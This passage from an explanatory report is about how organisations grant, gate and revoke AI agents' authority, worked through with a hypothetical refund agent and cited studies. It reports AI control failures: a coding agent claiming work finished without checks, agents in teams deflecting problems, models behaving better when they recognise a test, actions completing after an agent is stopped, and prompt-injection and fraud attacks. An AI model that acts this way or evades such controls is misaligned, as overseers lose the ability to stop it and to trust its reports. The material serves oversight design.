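$$\rho_t < \rho_{t-3}, \qquad \rho_t \le \tau, \qquad \text{and a person authorises it.}$$

The latest batch must need fewer corrections than the one three batches earlier, and its correction rate must not exceed a fixed limit $\tau$. If the organisation has a reliable way to score quality, enough outputs must also pass that check. The system automatically lowers a skill's level if its correction rate gets too high or its inputs become too unfamiliar, and the agent must then meet the whole promotion rule again.

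Making promotion harder than demotion is sensible, but the details need work. An agent that needs no corrections can never be promoted, because zero is not less than zero. At the top level, people stop reviewing each output, so they make fewer corrections even if the agent is getting worse. The correction rate can then trigger a demotion only if someone keeps checking a sample, as in Utah. A low rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

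Weber and Taneja have not tested whether these rules promote the right agents, and no agent gained or lost authority in their pilot. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each part, and another AI model scored the answers. When the topic changed, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and switching to a different method of producing answers restored it. This is modest evidence that software can detect and correct a drop in quality.

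Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, work from the record of what coding agents actually did. They propose five levels:

| Level | The agent may | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files, with approval | An accurate log, and a report of unchecked work |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim of finished work checked or flagged, and no leaked secrets |
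| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Traceable hand-offs, and at least 95% of claims checked |
| L4 | Release software within set rules | A signed record of each change, independent tests, and automatic loss of the level if results worsen |

They then measured how far Copilot, a coding agent, was from these standards, using 45 work sessions that one of them had with it. Of the 322 tasks that the agent edited code for and marked as complete, only 42% had any check between those two steps. They estimate that about 23% of the exchanges in which the agent changed code ended without a check after the last change.

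These figures come from one developer and one product, and they depend on what counts as a check. The unchecked share fell from 42% to 25% as Khan and K S learned to recognise more of the ways the agent tested its work. A final correction for errors brought it to 23%. Their prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as evidence. It can't grant or remove authority, and the levels are untested. Still, the measurements show why a gate should not accept an agent's own report that it has finished.

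### Waiting fourteen days

A waiting period is a different kind of control. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI more capable).

A fixed wait is easier for outsiders to understand than a threshold, a company can't pass it by choosing an easy test, and it gives staff time to find problems before they depend on the model. But a dangerous model and a safe one both qualify after 14 days. The wait can screen out dangerous models only if people test the model during it and the company has decided which results would extend it. The FAA's original requirement of 12 months on 120-minute routes was also a wait, but the airline had to fly those routes during it, and the engines had to meet a shutdown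 rate at the end.

### What a gate should ask for

An operating record helps a company estimate how often an agent fails. That estimate may be wrong, so the company also needs evidence about how bad a failure could become.

The agent's record has to come from the conditions in which it will use its new authority. The Patriot system's 1991 record against missiles did not cover airspace with many friendly aircraft. For an agent, the conditions include its model, tools, users and types of task. If some of these are new, the company should test them first or exclude them from the new authority.

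Ordinary work also contains few attacks, so testers have to attack the agent deliberately. Arora and colleagues propose that a team list these attacks before deployment. For their hospital agent, the list includes instructions hidden in discharge notes and attempts to gain extra permissions by combining tools. They cite an index of 30 deployed agents, 25 of which had no published internal safety evaluation. Any good test result is weaker evidence because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

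The company should also practise stopping the agent. Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting its router and spent 45 minutes looking for the fault. Whoever would be on duty should do the drill, with no advance warning, while the agent is in the middle of a task. Multiplying the minutes this takes by the agent's actions per minute gives the number of further actions to expect before the agent is stopped in a real emergency. The drill may also reveal half-finished work that someone has to complete.

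A company also needs to test separately whether it can recover from an agent's mistakes. If PocketOS had tried deleting and restoring a test volume, it would have learned that deleting a volume also deleted its backups. When a company can't undo an action, it can sometimes delay the action long enough for someone to cancel it. If it can do neither, it has to limit the agent to actions whose worst outcome it could withstand.

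Someone also has to be able to intervene. Before the Green Line's planned start, 158 of its 162 active operators had qualified in automatic operation. The co-pilots of Air France 447, by contrast, had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The company should check that reviewers catch planted errors and that someone is available whenever the agent runs. If the agent works all night, it needs a person on call or a lower limit after hours.

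A gate this thorough would be excessive for an agent that formats documents. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) suggest that organisations should require more confidence for more severe actions. They don't give numerical thresholds, so each organisation would have to set its own.

### From one agent to a team

A company may test an agent alone and then use it in a team of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) examines why teams can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

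Putting the agents in a group chat or having them criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. How a company organises its agents can therefore change how safely they act, even if every agent passed its test alone. These results come from two kinds of task, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

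A team can also combine permissions that are harmless separately. In an example from Armesto and Kolb, an organisation lets people draft payment instructions or approve payments, but forbids anyone to do both for the same payment. Two agents that share instructions and a model may satisfy this rule while providing little of the independent judgement it was meant to ensure.

Mistakes are also harder to trace in a team of agents. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session read a file that another had changed. A method that looked only for sessions starting within ten minutes of another session's end found six of the 24. The typical gap between the change and the next use was almost nine days. A company that wants to know which agent introduced an error therefore needs to track the files. It should also test the team as it will actually run, and again after adding an agent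 or changing who checks whom.

### A gate for small refunds

Consider a hypothetical online shop whose agent drafts refunds for a member of staff to approve. The shop wants the agent to issue small ones itself. It first works out what "small" should mean. Reviewing a draft takes two minutes and costs about 50p in wages. If testing shows that no more than 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong, and a wrong refund costs at most the limit $C$, unreviewed refunds cost less than reviews do when

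$$0.01 \times C < 50\text{p}, \quad \text{so} \quad C < £50.$$

The shop chooses £30 to leave some margin. It also limits the agent to one refund per order and £500 in refunds a day, all paid to the card the customer used. The payment software enforces these limits. The agent can't change a customer's payment details, because that permission combined with refunds would let it send money to anyone.

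The shop then writes down the gate before it looks at any results:

- **Record.** In the next 475 drafts for refunds of up to £30, staff find at most one that is wrong. The drafts must cover a busy sale period and every type of refund the agent will issue.
- **Reviewers.** Staff catch at least 27 of 30 bad drafts that a manager has planted among the real ones, which don't count toward the 475.
- **Attacks.** The agent refuses all of 60 fraudulent requests, including false claims that a manager has already agreed. Separately, the payment software blocks every test refund that breaks a limit.
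- **Stop.** The evening supervisor turns off the agent's refunds during a busy period, without warning. No new refund goes out after one minute, and unfinished cases return to staff.
- **Recovery.** The payment software holds each refund for 24 hours. Staff cancel ten test refunds during that time, and none reaches a card.

Finding one error in 475 drafts supports the 1% figure only if staff notice every error. If they catch 27 of the 30 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 76%, which raises the bound on the agent's error rate from 1% to about 1.3%. At the £30 limit, errors would then cost an average of no more than 39p per refund, still less than a review.

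The attack test is weaker. After sixty refusals, a success rate of up to about 5% is still plausible, even for the kinds of fraud the shop tried. A customer who discovers a trick can also repeat it or tell others, so the shop can't rely on an average loss for fraud. It relies on the £500 daily limit, and on the 24-hour hold if staff notice the pattern in time.

If the agent passes, the shop can reduce its checks in stages, much as Utah does. Staff review each of the first 100 refunds before the software releases it, refunds 101 to 500 after they are paid, and then a random 50 a week. At each stage, the error rate has to stay within the 1% limit before the checks are reduced.

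After a failed test or a change to the system, the shop may need to repeat only some of the tests. If the drafts are good but refunds keep going out for ten minutes after the supervisor turns them off, the shop can repair the switch and repeat only the shutoff drill. If it replaces the agent's model, it has to repeat the draft and attack tests, but the tests of the payment limits and the 24-hour hold still count as long as nobody has changed the payment software.

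## What should trigger a reduction, and how should it be made?

By the time the online shop's agent passes its gate and begins issuing refunds of up to £30, the shop should also have written down what would make it take back some of that authority. Otherwise it will have to improvise, as the invoice company did in September, while refunds are still going out.

### Five triggers

Five kinds of event can justify a reduction, and they call for different responses:

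| Trigger | Example for the refund agent | Immediate response | What people then investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached hard limit | A £45 refund reaches a customer's card | Software stops all refunds | Why the payment software let it through |
| Rising failure rate | Staff find six wrong refunds among 200 | Software returns refunds to staff approval | Whether the agent, the work or the checking changed |
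| Serious near miss | Staff cancel 15 refunds to one fraudster during the 24-hour hold | Whoever finds it stops all refunds | How the fraud got past the agent |
| Evidence that no longer applies | The shop replaces the agent's model | Software returns refunds to staff approval | Which earlier tests still count |
| Loss of monitoring or control | The log stops recording, or the off switch fails a test | Software stops new refunds | What the agent did in the meantime |

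If an agent attempts a £45 refund and the payment software blocks it, the limit has held. One attempt may be an ordinary mistake, so the shop can count it as a failure like any other. A £45 refund that gets through is much more serious, even if the shop owed the customer the money. The shop relied on its limits to keep the agent's worst mistakes affordable, and now it doesn't know how large those mistakes could be.

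Automatic responses work best when software can recognise the event with certainty and people can easily undo the response. A near miss rarely qualifies, because software that could recognise it would often have blocked the action. A person has to notice it, and should be able to stop the refunds with a single command.

Losing the log justifies a reduction even if nothing suggests that the agent has made a mistake, because the shop can no longer tell whether it has. To make this response automatic, the shop can give the agent credentials that expire after a few minutes unless the monitoring system renews them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that such credentials limit how long an agent keeps its authority after losing its controller. They suit refunds, which can wait, but a driverless car on a freeway has to keep enough authority to reach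 a safe place to stop.

### Setting a threshold

Even a good agent sometimes fails, so the shop needs a threshold for reducing the agent's authority. Suppose the shop accepts a failure rate of 1% and counts the errors in each window of 200 refunds that its staff check. At that rate, the agent would make two errors per window on average, though some windows would contain none and others four or five. The shop therefore sets the threshold at six.

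When failures are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each count. With an average of $\lambda$ failures per window, the chance of six or more is

$$P(X \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

If the failure rate is still 1%, then $\lambda = 200 \times 0.01 = 2$, and the chance of a false alarm is about 1.7% per window. If the rate has risen to 4%, then $\lambda = 8$, and the chance of detecting the rise is about 81%. Moving the threshold improves one of these figures at the expense of the other:

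| Failures that reduce authority | False alarm (rate still 1%) | Detection (rate now 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 96% |
| 5 | 5% | 90% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 81% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 55% |

Lengthening the window to 400 refunds, with a threshold of ten failures, cuts false alarms to 0.8% and raises detection to 96%, but the shop needs twice as many checks. Smaller increases in the failure rate are much harder to catch. If the rate only doubles to 2%, a window of 200 has about a 21% chance of containing at least six failures.

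Windows can also take a long time to fill. Once the agent is established, the shop's staff check 50 refunds a week, so 200 checks take four weeks. An agent that issues 25 refunds a day would make 700 in that time, and at a 4% failure rate 28 of them would be wrong. The £30 limit keeps the loss to £840 at most. The shop should act as soon as staff find the sixth error, without waiting for the window to end. This adds no false alarms, because later refunds can't lower the count. (Recounting the latest 200 refunds after every check would add some, because it creates many overlapping windows.)

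An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the 1% limit would set off a false alarm in 1.7% of windows. The shop would have one about every four and a half years, but a company that checks 1,000 actions a day would have one about every 12 days, so it would probably want a higher threshold. An agent that fails 0.3% of the time would set off the trigger in fewer than one window in 20,000.

### When one event is enough

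Counting errors gives a refund that is £2 too high the same weight as one that goes to a thief. The shop can tolerate far fewer severe failures than ordinary errors, so even one is strong evidence that the agent falls short of the shop's standard. If the shop would accept one severe failure in 100,000 refunds, an agent that just met this standard would have only a 0.2% chance of a severe failure in any 200 refunds. One severe failure would therefore be more surprising than six ordinary errors.

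Over 50,000 refunds, that chance rises to 39%, and one severe failure no longer shows that the agent falls short of the standard. The shop should still stop the refunds at once, because waiting for more evidence means waiting for another severe failure, while a temporary stop takes some staff time. Shajari argues that one severe observation may justify intervening, while repeated harmless ones need not. A near miss should count as much as the harm it nearly caused, because the agent behaved the same way and only luck or another safeguard prevented the damage.

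### Gradual declines

A rule that looks for sudden changes can miss a slow one. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule that gives an agent one of six levels of authority based on a score that combines trust, stability and risk. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent immediately falls to the level the new score supports. To rise one level, it needs three sufficiently high scores in a row.

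They ran the rule on 100 simulated histories, each with a 20-step period in which the agent's condition was poor. When the decline was sudden, the agent held more authority than its score supported for an average of 0.8 of those 20 steps. When they spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps, it held too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 steps. A slower rule, which waited for three low scores before each reduction, did better on gradual declines, leaving the agent with too much authority for about 10 steps.

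The first rule fails because a score can lose 0.40 in five consecutive drops of 0.08, none of which reaches 0.10. Adding a fixed floor solves this, because the agent then loses authority whenever its score falls too low, however slowly. The shop's threshold of six errors works this way, as does the demotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice*, which applies whenever the correction rate is too high. Shihab and colleagues simulated their scores, so their results show how the rules behave but not whether such a score would track a real agent's reliability.

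### Claude Code's return to manual approval

Claude Code already uses an automatic trigger. According to Anthropic, when auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. If no user is present, the process ends.

Anthropic did not want a single block to end a session because the check wrongly blocks about 0.4% of ordinary actions. A session of 500 actions would have an 87% chance of at least one false block, so few long tasks would finish. Three false blocks in a row are much less likely, unless the agent keeps retrying the same harmless action. More often, three blocks in a row will mean that the agent is stuck or keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. The limit of twenty blocks in total is a cruder test because it is the same for sessions of any length. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach it after about 5,000 actions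 on average.

This reduction may protect users less than it seems to, because it returns the decision to people who approve nearly every prompt. A user who has just seen three blocks may be more careful, but Anthropic's study did not test that. According to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, an unofficial guide, approving the prompted action also turns auto mode back on. If that is right, one careless click can allow a dangerous action and restore the agent's authority. Keeping the block in place would be safer for actions that could destroy live data. Similarly, Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders.

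### Authority that depends on current evidence

The evidence for an agent's authority can stop applying before anything has gone wrong, in which case counting failures doesn't help. Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), which Shajari proposed in November 2026, addresses this by linking authority to the reasons for it. Evidence, such as a test result, supports a claim, such as "this model can trade safely alone in a normal market". The organisation's policy converts supported claims into authority, up to a ceiling that the agent's owner has set.

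When something changes, ACCA looks up which evidence depended on it, which claims relied on that evidence, and how much authority those claims supported. Replacing the model might remove the agent's authority to trade while leaving its authority to analyse shares. Changing something that no evidence depends on, such as a dashboard's colour scheme, doesn't affect the agent's authority.

Each time an agent's authority changes, the system assigns a new number, called an epoch, and it marks every approval with the current epoch. Suppose a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. Software that checked only for an approval would still send the order. ACCA compares the two numbers just before the order goes out, rejects the order because they differ, and requires a new approval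 under the lower limit.

Shajari tested ACCA only in controlled, simulated trading scenarios. In one, the market moved outside the conditions covered by the agent's tests. The agent's limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated trades. It regained its authority when the market returned to the tested conditions. In another scenario, the software refused an approval from an earlier epoch before the approval reached the simulated broker. That test presented the old approval directly, so it did not cover an order waiting in a queue, or a real broker that might accept an order between the last check and a change in authority.

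ACCA leaves open how far authority should fall. When Shajari gave two policies the same loss of evidence, one stopped live trading and the other still allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The system also can't respond to unrecorded changes. If the shop's supplier replaced the model without notice, the epoch would stay the same and old approvals would keep working. Because the prototype uses one number for all of an agent's authority, lowering one limit cancels unrelated pending approvals.

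### Making the reduction

An agent's actions may continue after the organisation tries to stop the agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that their pause, cancel and timeout controls did not reliably stop actions already under way.

Zhu and Wang describe how an agent's transaction can go through after the agent has been stopped. A controller successfully cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and detects that its process has ended. But the agent had already reserved something at another service and put a message in that service's queue. A remote worker later reads the message and completes the transaction.

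One proposal is to first retire the old authority centrally, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every service that could carry out an action would then have to refuse requests that depend on the old authority. In a small test suite, cancelling the task did not stop a late action, and neither did retiring the authority without the refusals. Combining the two steps blocked it.

For the refund agent, a safe reduction could go as follows:

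1. The payment software stops accepting new refunds from the agent. The shop doesn't rely on telling the agent to stop.
2. Staff deal with the refunds under way. They cancel wrong ones during the 24-hour hold, release correct ones, and finish any case in which the agent has promised a customer money but not sent it.
3. The shop revokes the agent's credentials for issuing refunds, including any it passed to other agents or scheduled jobs.
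4. Staff compare payments with orders until they know whether each refund has gone out, and a named person is responsible for every case still open.
5. The supervisor tells everyone on duty that refunds now need staff approval, and their screens show the same.
6. The shop preserves the logs, approvals, instructions and model version before anyone repairs or restarts the agent.

The order can change. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, the shop should revoke the agent's credentials first, even though this will leave some cases half finished. If the system might overwrite the logs, the shop should also start copying them immediately.

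Restoring an earlier version of the software can have unexpected effects. When Knight's engineers restored old code, they spread the fault. The shop should go back only to an arrangement it has tested with its current software and settings. Staff need to know which mode the system is in because a familiar command may now have a different effect, as the order to ready Patriot's launchers did. They also need time to take over, which the pilots of Air France 447 did not have when their autopilot disconnected.

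The shop may not be able to confirm that everything has stopped, so Zhu and Wang allow three answers: no action can still take effect under the old authority, at least one can, or the evidence is incomplete. Incomplete evidence never counts as confirmation, however long the shop waits. If the shop's payment provider doesn't respond, staff should assume that the refunds it holds could still go out.

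A reduction can also stop more work than it should. Two agents may share a worker, each with its own permission to use it. If one agent loses its permission, Zhu and Wang would let the worker continue for the other, but only if the other agent's permission is sufficient by itself.

### Interrupted service and hidden failures

Automatic reduction saves the time people would spend arguing about whether to act, but it will sometimes restrict an agent that has not got worse. The harm from such a false alarm depends on what replaces the agent. If refunds go back to staff approval, a false alarm costs the shop about £12.50 a day (25 reviews at 50p each), which is low enough to justify a sensitive trigger. When an interruption could itself hurt someone, as with missile defence, people should prepare a safe fallback in advance so that they don't have to choose between a faulty system and none.

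An agent can often keep doing part of its job when its authority is reduced. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an option called "narrow", in which an agent continues its task with fewer permissions. The refund agent could keep drafting refunds while staff issue them. Narrowing works only if the change reaches every system that checks the agent's permissions.

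Outsiders may deliberately trigger a reduction, which Shajari calls an authority-denial attack. For example, a group of customers could send the agent misleading requests until it made enough errors that staff had to handle every refund again. To defend against this, Shajari suggests acting immediately on strong evidence of a critical failure but looking for a second source when the evidence is ambiguous. Shajari has not tested how well this works.

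Staff may also have a reason not to report errors if a sixth error triggers weeks of extra reviews that they have to do. If they leave out half the errors, a true failure rate of 4% looks like 2%, and the chance of detecting it in one window falls from 81% to 21%.

The shop can reduce this temptation by having someone outside the refund team check the weekly sample and by giving the team extra help during a reduction. Managers shouldn't punish people for reporting errors, and they should treat a sudden drop in reports as a possible sign that monitoring has failed. Mild reductions help too, because people have less reason to hide an error that leads to a week of approvals than one that shuts the agent down.

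### Who may reduce authority and who may restore it

US offshore drilling rules let many people stop work but very few restart it. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, regulators required oil companies to let any worker, including a contractor, stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2013), workers must be able to do this without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must obey immediately, and the person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way.

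Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger is over. The company must record that decision in writing, and everyone must know at all times who holds this authority. The stop-work rule was still in the federal code in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

The same division suits AI agents. An unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a late one, and the first person to see a problem may be junior. A customer-service worker, the evening supervisor and the monitoring software should all be able to reduce the refund agent's authority without approval. The agent should also be able to give up authority, for example if its data looks wrong, but not to restore it. Shajari would let an agent ask for more authority but not judge whether there is enough evidence to grant it.

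A named person who has seen the results of the investigation should be responsible for restoring the agent's authority. After a serious failure, that person should not be the manager whose costs fall when the agent returns. The offshore rule doesn't require this independence, but Washington's Metro had to satisfy a separate regulator before it could resume automatic train operation.

The evidence needed to restore authority depends on why the agent lost it. If the log failed, staff can check the refunds issued while it was down, confirm that it works again and restore the agent's full authority. If a market returns to the conditions in which a company tested its trading agent, the test results apply again, and software can restore the agent's authority automatically, as Shajari's prototype did.

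After a rise in errors, the shop should find and fix the cause, then repeat the relevant parts of the original gate. A week without errors is not enough, because an agent that still fails 4% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through 50 checks without an error. The gate allows at most one error in 475 drafts, and even an agent that fails 2% of the time has less than a one in 1,000 chance of meeting that standard. Setting a stricter standard for restoring authority than for keeping it also prevents a borderline agent from gaining and losing authority every few weeks.

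The shop can then restore authority in stages, perhaps starting with refunds of up to £10. It should also set a date for deciding what to do if the investigation stalls, because a temporary precaution can otherwise last for years, as it did on Washington's Metro.
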